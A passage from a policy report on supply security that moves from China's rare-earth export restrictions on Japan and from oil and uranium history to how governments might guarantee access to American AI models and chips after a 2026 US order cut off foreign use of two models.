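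China treated Japan more harshly after its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested in November 2025 that Japanese forces could become involved in a war over Taiwan. In January 2026, China restricted exports to Japan of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It did not list the goods covered, as Leilani Chavez (2026) reported in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*. China's foreign ministry says the aim is to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). Restrictions justified on security grounds are harder to challenge under trade law than the quotas were.

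Meanwhile, other buyers did well. Evenett (2026) found in *Divide and Rule?* that in the six months after the truce with Washington, China exported more rare-earth magnets than in the same period of any of the previous four years, but distributed them unevenly among its trading partners.

### How Japan's preparations held up

Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82% in the first half of 2026, to 13 tonnes, and those of yttrium fell by 74%, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). China sent Japan no key intermediate forms of tungsten, a metal used in cutting tools, from January until at least June. Japanese firms ran down their stocks, but light rare earths, which are not under Chinese export controls, continued to arrive (The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral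 exports to Japan* (2026)).

China's restrictions fell on heavy rare earths, where Japan was weakest. Lynas mostly supplies light ones, so the restrictions have hardly tested Japan's main investment. Lynas had agreed to supply only about 30% of Japan's demand for heavy rare earths, a Sojitz representative told Argus. In March 2026, Lynas promised to set aside 75% of its heavy output for Japanese industry, according to Reuters' *Lynas revamps deal to supply rare earths to Japan* (2026).

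Recycling made a clear difference with tungsten. Mitsubishi Materials gets about 70% of its raw material from scrap. If a processor like this bought the other 30% from China and had a stock equal to 60 days of its total use, the stock would last

60 days ÷ 0.3 = 200 days.

The stockpile would have run out in July if supplies had stopped at the start of January. In August, China's exports of unwrought tungsten to Japan were still 94.7% lower than a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

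By July, company filings showed that mineral shortages were starting to affect the wider economy, as Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026) reported in *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*. In October Japan asked the United States to help persuade China to relax its controls. Japan's yttrium would last only a few months, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Naumova (2026) in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Yttrium cost $9 a kilogram inside China and at least $1,150 outside it. Japan's preparations had given its manufacturers most of a year's extra time but had not produced a replacement for Chinese heavy rare earths.

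### New stockpiles in the United States and Europe

The US government has long kept a National Defense Stockpile for wars and other emergencies, and Congress gave it $2 billion for new purchases in July 2025. In February 2026 President Trump announced Project Vault, a separate stockpile for civilian manufacturers, to be funded by a loan of up to $10 billion from the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, and almost $2 billion of private money. Companies that join choose the materials they need and help pay to hold them. Only members have a right to draw on the stockpile. They can use their share in normal times if they replace what they take, and can use all of it in a major disruption.

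The European Commission's RESourceEU plan of December 2025 aimed to mobilise €3 billion for mineral projects and proposed a European centre to organise joint purchasing and stockpiling. South Korea, like Japan, has a national stockpile.

The G7 countries have pledged to rely on no single country for more than 60% of their rare earths by 2030. Japan had reached that level by 2020 but still bought all its heavy rare earths from China, so an average across all rare earths is a poor measure of whether a factory can keep running.

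### The wrong metal in the wrong form

Oil stocks come in a few main types, yet the crude released in 2026 did little to relieve a diesel shortage. A mineral stockpile has to cover dozens of metals, each in several forms. Dysprosium, for example, can be stored as an oxide, a metal, an alloy or part of a finished magnet. Oxide suits many customers, but only if someone outside China can turn it into metal and alloy. A finished magnet needs no further processing but may fit only one motor.

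A factory has to stop when it runs out of any essential input, so

days of production = the smallest value of (stock ÷ daily use) among its inputs.

If a magnet maker has enough neodymium and boron for 180 days but enough dysprosium for 10, it can make its usual magnets for only 10 days. Buying more neodymium would enlarge the stockpile without extending production.

Governments often do not know which input will run out first. Tagami explains that chip manufacturers keep their processes so confidential that outsiders cannot tell which elements they use at each stage. His example is tungsten, which has many critical uses in chipmaking, though hardly anyone proposes to stockpile it for that purpose. Project Vault lets manufacturers choose the materials, which should reduce the risk of overlooking one, but this favours companies that can afford to join and may leave out a small supplier of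 one vital part.

### Flooding and starving the market

A dominant supplier can make a stockpile more expensive by selling less while buyers are filling it, and price rises from other causes have the same effect. South Korea planned to raise its rare-earth stocks to 180 days in 2022, but the price of neodymium oxide had risen in a year from $90,750 to $159,000 a tonne, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Plans Emergency Stockpile of Rare Earths for 180 Days*. A budget that would have bought 180 days of supply at the old price would buy 103 days at the new one.

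The supplier can instead flood the market. This makes a stockpile cheaper to fill, but it can bankrupt the mines and refineries that would have replaced Chinese supply when the stock ran out. Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 after prices collapsed.

Japan's revised contract with Lynas protects against flooding. It sets a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium a year, according to SMM's *Lynas Amends Supply Deal with JARE, Securing 5,000 Tons of NdPr* (2026). If China pushed the market price down to $60, the Japanese buyer would pay an extra

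$50 × 5 million kilograms = $250 million a year.

In return, the buyer receives 30% of any amount above $150 a kilogram, up to $10 million a year. It would reach that limit at a price of about $157. The buyer could therefore lose far more than it could gain, as with any insurer. The US Defense Department gave the current owner of Mountain Pass the same $110 minimum price in 2025.

Flooding the market is expensive for the supplier too. A country that sold 50,000 tonnes at $60 a kilogram instead of $110 would lose $2.5 billion in revenue. But Chinese magnet makers buy much of China's output and would benefit from the lower price, so China as a whole would lose much less.

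Tagami thinks price floors can work for battery metals but not for heavy rare earths, whose market is too small. For those, he wants allied governments to build shared refineries and guarantee to buy all the output for a fixed period, partly for stockpiles. The stockpiles would help keep a second supplier in business.

Secrecy makes such cooperation harder. Japan keeps its stock levels and its demand for heavy rare earths secret because China might otherwise work out how long a cutoff would have to last. But partners that cannot see each other's stocks cannot easily check that everyone is contributing. Members of the International Energy Agency do this with their monthly oil reports. Energi Media's *Designing an effective strategic stockpiling system for critical minerals* recommends clear and transparent rules for releases, which a government could publish while keeping the quantities secret.

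## Whether diverse markets secure supply better than guarantees

Governments stockpile oil, gas and minerals because they expect that markets will one day fail to supply them. Some economists and industry officials reply that a buyer with enough sellers to choose from seldom needs a reserve or a guarantee. Their argument assumes that many sellers offer the good, that their products are interchangeable, and that traders can redirect shipments when a contract or a route fails. Under these conditions, a seller who refuses a particular buyer only changes who supplies whom. The argument requires all three conditions, and some goods meet them much better than others.

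### Churchill's nine sources of oil

In 1913 the Royal Navy was moving from coal, which Britain mined, to oil, which it imported. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, defended the change in the House of Commons on 17 July. "Safety and certainty in oil lie in variety, and in variety alone", he said, according to Hansard (1913), the record of parliamentary debates. He named nine places that could supply the navy then or soon, among them Burma, Persia, Texas and Trinidad. The navy burned less than 200,000 tons of oil a year out of a world output of nearly 50 million, or 0.4%. If another power frightened one of these countries into banning exports to Britain, the rest could easily make up the loss.

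In the same speech, Churchill argued against relying on the open market. The price of oil had almost doubled in less than two years, and he complained that "the open market is becoming an open mockery". He was sure the navy could always get oil, but feared it would have to pay more than any other buyer would. He therefore wanted to sign contracts of about five years immediately and, in the longer run, to build a reserve large enough for a war and control some oil at its source. In 1914 the government bought a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company.

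Oil from all nine sources also reached Britain by sea, so adding a tenth overseas source would not have reduced the risk to supply if Britain lost command of the sea. Churchill accepted that the plan depended on this command, without which the country would lose its imported corn and cotton as well.

### Adelman's single pool

Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a purer version of the market case. In *The Real Oil Problem* (2004), he wrote that it is only a minor exaggeration to say every barrel in the world competes with every other, because ships can change destination. Suppose exporter A stops selling Country X its usual million barrels a day and sells them to Country Y instead. Y then needs a million fewer from exporter B, which can sell them to X. Country X pays a little more for freight, but it suffers seriously only if A also cuts its output,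 which raises the price for Y as well.

Adelman's main evidence is the 1973 oil embargo. Arab producers singled out the United States, but by his estimate its oil supply held up only slightly worse than Japan's and slightly better than Western Europe's. He blamed the queues at American filling stations on domestic price controls and allocation rules. If his figures are right, the attempt to cut off one buyer failed almost completely.

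The pool did not protect anyone from the cartel's output cuts. The real price of oil rose by about 1,300% between 1970 and 1980, which Adelman considered the true oil problem. He wanted the United States to sell oil from its public reserve to lower prices and discourage speculation. He objected to the International Energy Agency's 7% trigger because it required a physical shortage, which a rising price would always prevent.

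### A fuel market with a perfect record

Uranium traders made a similar case against the IAEA's fuel bank. Steve Kidd, then deputy head of the World Nuclear Association, called such a bank "largely unnecessary" for South-East Asia, according to *Taking It to the Fuel Bank* (2010), a post on the American industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes. Kidd expected Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to have no more trouble buying uranium than Japan, which had built a large nuclear industry without any of its own.

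The industry's record supports him. The World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* found that no reactor had ever lost output because of a supply disruption. The market had coped with a fire at an Australian producer's plant, a flood at a big Canadian mine, breakdowns in uranium conversion and bad weather that delayed Russian exports. Goldschmidt likewise found no case in which a state with comprehensive safeguards had to shut down a reactor because suppliers denied it fuel.

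But the market deserves only part of the credit. The association itself mentions utilities' stocks alongside their choice of suppliers. Neff and Jacoby (1979) estimated in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* that most major nuclear countries could keep their reactors running for three to six years after losing their uranium supply. That would be long enough to wait out a refusal like the one in 1977, when Canada withheld uranium that Japan had under contract. Goldschmidt adds that uranium producers formed a cartel in the mid-1970s, and that the West's only enrichment supplier at one point either refused new orders or imposed very restrictive terms.

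The blog replied to Kidd that the bank would supplement the market only where the market failed. Kidd might be right that the market would never fail, but countries that feared a failure might still want the bank.

### Risks that contracts leave out

The case for formal guarantees starts with Neff and Jacoby's distinction between market risk and sovereign risk. Market risks include strikes, accidents and price swings, and a buyer and seller can agree in advance who bears them. Sovereign risk is the chance that a government changes the terms of trade or forbids it, which no contract between two companies can prevent. Neff and Jacoby thought having many producers would reduce this risk, but too few countries sold uranium and enrichment.

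Having several suppliers also helps less when the same political concern leads all their governments to restrict exports. In the 1970s, Canada, the United States and Australia all tightened their export conditions, or set out to do so, because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Most Canadian uranium also went through American enrichment plants, so a customer who had bought it from Canada could still need American approval to receive the fuel. A physical disruption can also affect several suppliers at once, as when the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 held back oil from several exporters. For heavy rare earths, Japan had hardly any supplier besides China.

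Private buyers may also spend too little on backup supply because they don't count the losses an outage would cause other people. Suppose an electricity company could keep a second AI model tested and ready for $2 million a year. It estimates a 5% chance each year of losing its main model, which would cost the company $20 million and its customers another $80 million. The company's own expected loss is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million a year, so it doesn't buy the second model. The expected loss to the country as a whole is $5 million a year, so the second model would be worth its price. More competition among AI developers might lower that price, but it would not make the company count its customers' losses. A subsidy or a legal duty could make the company take those losses into account.

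None of this shows that a guarantee will work, because the government making the promise may be the one most likely to break it.

### A reserve for the first month

A reserve and a second supplier serve different purposes, so the better plans combine them. The World Nuclear Association, despite Kidd's doubts, proposed three layers of protection. The first was the ordinary market. The second would apply if a political dispute stopped one enrichment company from serving a customer. The other companies would then take over in equal shares, on terms fixed beforehand, once the IAEA had confirmed that the customer was eligible. The third was government stocks of enriched uranium, which would be used if the companies could not deliver.

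That order suits uranium, because a reactor has fuel inside it and more on the way. Neff and Jacoby calculated that a failed delivery of natural uranium would take nearly two years to interrupt electricity. Live access to an AI model stops within hours, so the reserve has to cover the gap until a new supplier can take over.

A hypothetical firm loses $10 million a day without AI and needs 30 days to move its work to another developer's model of equal quality. Keeping a weaker model on its own machines would cut the loss to $2 million a day from the start.

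| Protection | Loss in an 18-day cutoff | Loss in a one-year cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | $180 million | $3,650 million |
| Second developer only | $180 million | $300 million |
| Weaker model only | $36 million | $730 million |
| Both | $36 million | $60 million |

Switching to a second developer takes too long to help in a cutoff as short as the one in June 2026, and in a long cutoff the drawbacks of relying on its weaker model add up.

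### Three developers and one government

The table is correct only if the second developer is still operating when the first one stops. It may not be, because a common-cause failure stops several suppliers at once.

Suppose a customer can buy from three AI developers, and each has a 10% chance of being unavailable for the whole of a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is once in a thousand years on average.

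Now suppose all three answer to one government, which has a 2% chance each year of ordering them to stop. Each developer's total risk is still 10%, so its chance of failing for its own reasons is about 8.2%. Then

chance of total loss = c + (1 − c) × p³ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%,

where c is the chance of the order and p is each developer's own risk. Nothing about any single developer has changed, yet the customer is about twenty times as likely to lose everything.

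| Suppliers | Yearly chance of losing all |
|---|---|
| Three with independent risks | 0.10% |
| Three under one government | 2.05% |
| Four under that government | 2.00% |
| Three under it and an outsider with a 10% risk | 0.21% |
| Three under it and an outsider with a 30% risk | 0.62% |
| Three under it and a 10%-risk outsider that half of such orders also stop | 1.1% |

A fourth developer under the same government adds almost no protection against the order. A developer outside that government's control adds far more, even if it fails three times as often, provided its failures are independent. If the same government can also reach the outside developer half the time, for example through its chips, most of the benefit disappears. The 2% is invented, and one episode in 2026 is too little to estimate the real figure, but for any plausible value, the shared risk has the largest effect on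 the result.

### American, Chinese and European models

Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four substantive providers that sell closed models through an API. The leading ones, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American. Buying from all three protects a customer well against a price rise or a technical failure at one of them.

The June order named only two of Anthropic's models, but its reasoning could have applied to the whole industry. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new releases, because no safeguard in use resists every attempt to bypass it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing this, but the government's request in the same weeks that OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 suggests the warning was reasonable.

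One of Adelman's premises was that oil exporters could not isolate the United States in 1973, so it kept getting oil. The order had the opposite result in June, when Americans also lost the two models because Anthropic could not isolate foreign users. Adelman also expected exporters never to stop selling, because they would lose money. Reiners sees the harm to American companies as a restraint on Washington, but this restraint is weaker, because an oil state that stops selling loses its own revenue, whereas most of the revenue lost in June was Anthropic's.

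Chinese open-weight models are outside American control once a customer has downloaded them. Reiners considers them comparable to American models and much cheaper to run. But new versions depend on a few companies under another powerful government. The EU now calls China a "systemic rival" and is trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese technology, so a European ministry may find its best alternative to American suppliers politically unacceptable.

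Buying from European developers raises fewer political objections, but they are less independent than they look. Brookings describes the French company Mistral as increasingly reliant on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers. South Korea, another possible source, produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Washington may not welcome such alternatives. A draft State Department letter, reported in August, warned countries in its AI supply-chain group against joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The immediate target was China's rival organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project among allies. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

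All of these models depend on chips, so a chip shortage could affect them all at once. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. Only 30 countries had public cloud sites with the necessary chips. A country without such chips can download an open model but must rent machines to run the larger ones. But chips that an importer has already installed keep running after new sales stop.

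### How much worse the substitute is

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on what the test measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open models took to match earlier scores by the best proprietary models. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A customer that rules out Chinese models and chooses Ergo is therefore almost twice as far behind as one that chooses Kimi. Both gaps are shorter than the six to ten months that Epoch AI and *How far behind are open models* found for cyber capabilities and private tests.

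The gap also changes quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its release day in October, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 4 December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). If the scale stayed the same, the three-point gap roughly quadrupled in six weeks, during which Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models.

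The gap between open and closed models has narrowed and widened before. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four benchmarks into one score and found that Meta's open Llama 2 reached barely half the level of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, but closed models then moved ahead again. Interconnects calls this "perpetual catch-up". An importer can expect a substitute some months behind closed models, but cannot predict how wide the gap will be when a cutoff comes.

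### Switching models

The software changes needed to switch models can be trivial. Many AI developers copy the format of OpenAI's API, so a programmer can often switch a program to another model by changing the web address, password and model name. Willison ran Kimi K3.1 Pro this way with a single command on the day it was released. The model cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

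But Willison's test was to have a model draw a pelican on a bicycle. A bank that switches models must also check whether the new one makes different mistakes with its documents, and its lawyers must approve what happens to customers' data. Leicht points out that ordinary API contracts give little assurance that a customer can move its workflows to another developer. Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open ones have improved. This suggests that models are interchangeable for routine work, where a cheap one is good enough, but much less so for the hardest tasks.

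Rerouting also needs spare computing capacity. If a developer refuses to serve one country, it can use the freed computing power to serve customers it attracts from rivals, which then have room for the country it refused, much as in Adelman's oil market. If an order or a disaster idles the developer's machines, no capacity is freed. Suppose three equal developers each have capacity for 100 units of work and sell 90. If one stops completely, its customers need 90 units but the other two can offer only 20. The shortfall of 70 units is 26% of what all customers were using, and the scarce capacity will go to whoever pays most. In June, Anthropic's machines could still run its older models, so the suspension did not test what happens when a developer's machines stop.

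### When an AI importer can rely on the market

The case for relying on diverse markets is strongest when the problem lies with one company. A customer facing a price rise or a failing developer can switch to a rival, even one in the same country, if it has already tested the rival's model and there is spare capacity. For routine work, open-weight models strengthen this case and are safer than oil in one respect, because nobody can single out a buyer who already has a copy and the chips to run it.

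The case for diverse markets is weakest when a buyer needs the best model and the American government is restricting access to it. A buyer with three American contracts may then lose all of them at once, and no seller elsewhere has an equal product. A tax office that uses AI to summarise letters could probably manage with an older open model during the restriction, but a team defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest models would be using models more than half a year old.

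## Proposals to guarantee access to AI chips and models

Only the US government can promise that it will not restrict foreign access to American models, or that it will do so only for stated reasons. The EU asked for such a promise in the summer of 2026. By early December, the US government had offered its partners statements of common purpose and let some foreign organisations use restricted models, but no reported agreement required it to keep supplying anyone.

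### "Trusted partners" at Evian

The first discussions took place within days of the order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, reported on 16 June that delegates at the summit in Evian, France, had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. They had talked mainly to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. One diplomat said that the partners could be countries or companies. A government could claim access for its hospitals and banks if the country were the partner, but not if Washington picked individual firms.

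European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the summit on 17 June that Europe and America shared an interest in letting their citizens and companies "safely use the best AI models", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Diplomats expected no statement on the scheme, so there was no commitment to it.

Washington lifted the order two weeks later, which removed the immediate need for an exemption. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access at its discretion. Anthropic continued Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos, and planned to add 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the government had to approve the partner lists of both Glasswing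 and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter disputed that.

Trusted partners therefore exist, but Washington can change who is on the list. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). At a rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models improve by about 3.5 points in three months. That lag is minor for an office assistant but serious for an agency trying to find software flaws before attackers do.

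### What the EU obtained from Pax Silica

In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of states that aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined at a Washington summit that opened on 23 June 2026, according to Stratfor's *Brussels Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026). The order against Anthropic was still in force at the time.

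Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. Reiners reports that Viola first asked for a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, and that he left without one.

The EU did get an informal assurance that Pax Silica members would not have to copy American export controls, for instance on the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. According to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*, France had been one of the initiative's sharpest critics and described it as an attempt to "colonize" Europe. It dropped its objections after hearing the assurance, which protected the EU's freedom to export but did not guarantee it access to AI chips or models. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's own technological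 sovereignty and mentions no guarantee of access.

The Commission regards the text as a political declaration without legal force. If that is correct, neither side has a remedy when the other ignores the text. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticizes the EU for binding itself without a debate in the European Parliament.

In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and the risk to their regulatory autonomy (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). On 15 November ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration without the EU. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*,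 2026).

They agreed to treat supply chain protection as a shared effort and proposed five working groups, including one on the adoption of advanced AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration does not specify how governments will carry out its commitments. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish that Congress had appropriated any of it. A second project, worth up to $50 million, would verify cargo electronically, starting in Panama. It might speed up shipments from approved companies, but governments could still block shipments from leaving.

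### A promise to try

The United States has made the EU one promise about chips, in a trade framework of August 2025. The EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and promised to align its safeguards with US requirements. In return, the United States would "endeavor to facilitate" exports once those safeguards were in place. CEPA's *What the US-EU 40 Billion Chip Deal Means* observes that the United States only has to try, even after the EU has done its part, and that the clause does not ensure equal access for all 27 member states.

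The UAE's nuclear agreement used the same verb about fuel, which the Emiratis could buy from several countries. A European buyer that was denied Nvidia's chips would find them much harder to replace. It could also hardly prove a breach, because an official who considered its application for a year and then rejected it could claim to have tried.

In July 2026 the EU sent a delegation to Washington to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesman told Axios that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", which limits what the EU can offer in exchange. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a study for the research organisation RAND published that month, found no formal and durable AI partnership between the EU and the United States (Giambertoni, 2026).

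### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration's main programme for spreading American AI abroad gives its benefits to sellers. Under the American AI Exports Program, announced in July 2025, groups of companies assemble complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The Commerce Department took proposals from April to June 2026 and received 78, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). The groups the department selects can get help with financing, preferential treatment for export licences and diplomatic support in winning contracts.

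A foreign government that buys a package gets what its contract with the companies provides. Nothing in the published call for proposals gives it a claim against the US government. It can sue the companies if they fail to deliver, but they have a good defence if Washington has revoked a licence. The US government also has wide discretion over which proposals it selects. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, found no clear criteria or scoring system, only a test of the national interest.

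The rules on what a package may contain make buying one riskier. At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. No package may include an open-weight model from China. A customer that bought everything through a package would get its chips, cloud and models from suppliers under one government, and it would have none of the Chinese models that it could keep running after a cutoff. It could presumably still download one separately, if its contract allowed it to run that model on the machines.

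A limited exception lets a "national champion" lead one part of a package in its home country. For example, Mistral might supply the model for a French customer while American companies supplied most of the rest. That would protect the customer from an order aimed at American models but not from one aimed at the hardware.

Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the June order badly damaged the export strategy. GPPi expects Washington to keep promoting exports while using access as leverage. The two aims are compatible as long as American models are clearly better, because customers may still buy them even if they dislike the risk of losing access.

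### Unpublished rules for new models

Access to the newest models also depends on a framework that few outsiders have seen. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, told the national security agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the agencies were then to design a process through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

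OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 showed how the voluntary process could work. On 26 June the company limited the release to a small group of partners at the government's request, after sharing their names with officials. It got approval for a broad release on about 8 July. The delay was short, but foreign customers had no deadline to plan around and no way to object.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers cannot treat the process as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 release supports this claim. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

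For an importer, the most important uncertainty is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) raised this question in *The Many Open Questions* in October, when the framework was still secret and nobody outside could tell. A European ministry that wants early access to a new American model cannot judge its chances by reading a list of criteria, as an applicant to the IAEA's fuel bank can with the bank's five.

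### Reasons to keep control

The American government has serious reasons not to promise access to its most capable models. Recent models can find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists, and Mythos found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours during a government test, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. Anyone who took over an authorised account could use the same skill for attacks.

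The danger grows with the number of users. Suppose that each authorised organisation has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an attacker use its account, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one such incident is

1 − 0.995^n,

where n is the number of organisations. It is 39% for 100 organisations and 71% for 250. The 0.5% is invented, but for any similar figure, adding 150 partners makes a leak a good deal more likely.

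This is a reason to keep the list short, and it applies equally to American and foreign organisations. An allied cyber agency may well guard its account better than a small American company. Nationality matters instead because US officials can more easily inspect a domestic company and prosecute its staff, and because they cannot be sure that a foreign government will use a model only for defence.

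A supplier state also cannot know what it would be promising, because a promise of "the best model" made in 2026 would cover systems that nobody has built or tested. Low-enriched uranium, by contrast, will be the same material in ten years. Any government would want an exception for a model that proved unexpectedly dangerous, and Lutnick could have cited that exception in June.

Withholding models also creates security risks. Stanciuc quotes Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, who argues that allies can have every capability their adversaries have if they move first. Von der Leyen based her remark about shared interests partly on the links between European and American finance. Because of these links, a flaw that a European bank could not find in time might also hurt its American partners.

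### Helberg's reply

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, has given the fullest official answer to governments that want their own AI. His *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* attacks the idea, which he attributes to the United Nations, that every country needs a minimum of domestic computers, data and models. He predicts "synchronized mediocrity" if forty governments each fund a national champion. The forty companies would sell the same thing in markets too small to support even one, and American firms would have moved on by the time their rivals had copied last year's breakthrough.

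Helberg's example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States had no major manufacturer of the core radio equipment. Instead of creating one, it bought from allies and focused on the software and cloud services that run on the networks. He argues that countries should likewise combine their strengths, with one contributing compute and another minerals or capital. He also argues that a country should own the experience its firms gain by using AI, because a hoarded model will be out of date within a year.

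The economic half of the argument is strong and consistent with much of what Leicht writes about the cost of self-sufficiency. But the 5G comparison omits importers' worry that a supplier could cut them off. American phone companies could choose among several foreign manufacturers and keep using the base stations they had already installed, while buyers of live access to American models have neither protection.

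Helberg's essay does not mention access cutoffs, although Decode39, an Italian news site, dates it to the week of the June summit, when foreigners were still barred from Fable 5. Helberg asks governments to depend on trusted partners but does not assure them that those partners will deliver, whereas supplier states that wanted to discourage enrichment promised fuel in return.

### A guarantee from Washington

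Reiners thinks Washington should guarantee Europe's access because doing so would benefit the United States. Fear of a kill switch strengthens Europeans who want to buy less American technology, and it undermines the American plan for an allied AI industry that can compete with China's. The administration accepted similar reasoning in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China because it feared Chinese customers would turn to Huawei. Reiners also notes that the EU and Canada are looking at ways to bargain together and find alternatives.

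The US government would promise Europe access to American AI technology. How much the promise would help Europe if the US broke it would depend on its form. If Washington announced it as policy, a later order could override it, though officials would have to explain themselves to allies. A guarantee would also reduce the administration's leverage, and Reiners himself believes that Washington wants allies' loyalty while keeping the right to use its dominance. This is probably the main reason the US has not given the guarantee he wants.

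The UAE made a more modest request. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set controls, so that all of them apply similar standards. Consultation would not have kept Fable 5 running, but allies might have argued for a narrower order. Washington could also grant this request more easily, since it could consult allies and still decide alone.

### Contracts and data centres

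Leicht instead proposes that importing governments back framework contracts with the developers. Such a contract could set prices, reserve computing capacity and entitle customers to the full-strength version of each new model. A government that negotiates for thousands of customers has more bargaining power than any one of them, and it can afford to enforce the terms.

The penalties would have to be large enough to deter breach in a shortage. Suppose a contract reserves capacity for $500 million a year, and another customer then offers $800 million for it. The developer would gain $300 million by breaking the contract, so the damages would have to exceed that amount. With such penalties, framework contracts are a good remedy for price gouging and cuts in quantity. They offer much less protection against a US government order, because contracts usually excuse a party from doing what the law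 forbids.

A country could instead host data centres in return for guaranteed access. It would offer land, electricity and permits, and the developer or cloud company would reserve part of the capacity for local users. A 200-megawatt site, the size of the first part of the UAE campus, holds about 100,000 chips. A tenth of them would be enough to load at least 285 copies of the open-weight model Kimi K3, which needs at most 35 chips per copy. The host could then still use Kimi K3 if it lost access to every closed American model.

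The host's access to its reserved tenth depends on who controls the chips. If an American company owns them, Washington can order it not to serve the host, regardless of the contract, and the host could then only cut off the electricity or seize the equipment. A host that owned its tenth would be safer, but it would have to buy the chips and their replacements.

### Building models together

Under a plan led by researchers at Oxford, mid-sized economies would jointly develop advanced models. The members would promise one another money, chips and staff, and would share the resulting model. They would be splitting the cost of duplicating models they could buy, and the plan would not guarantee any of them access to American models.

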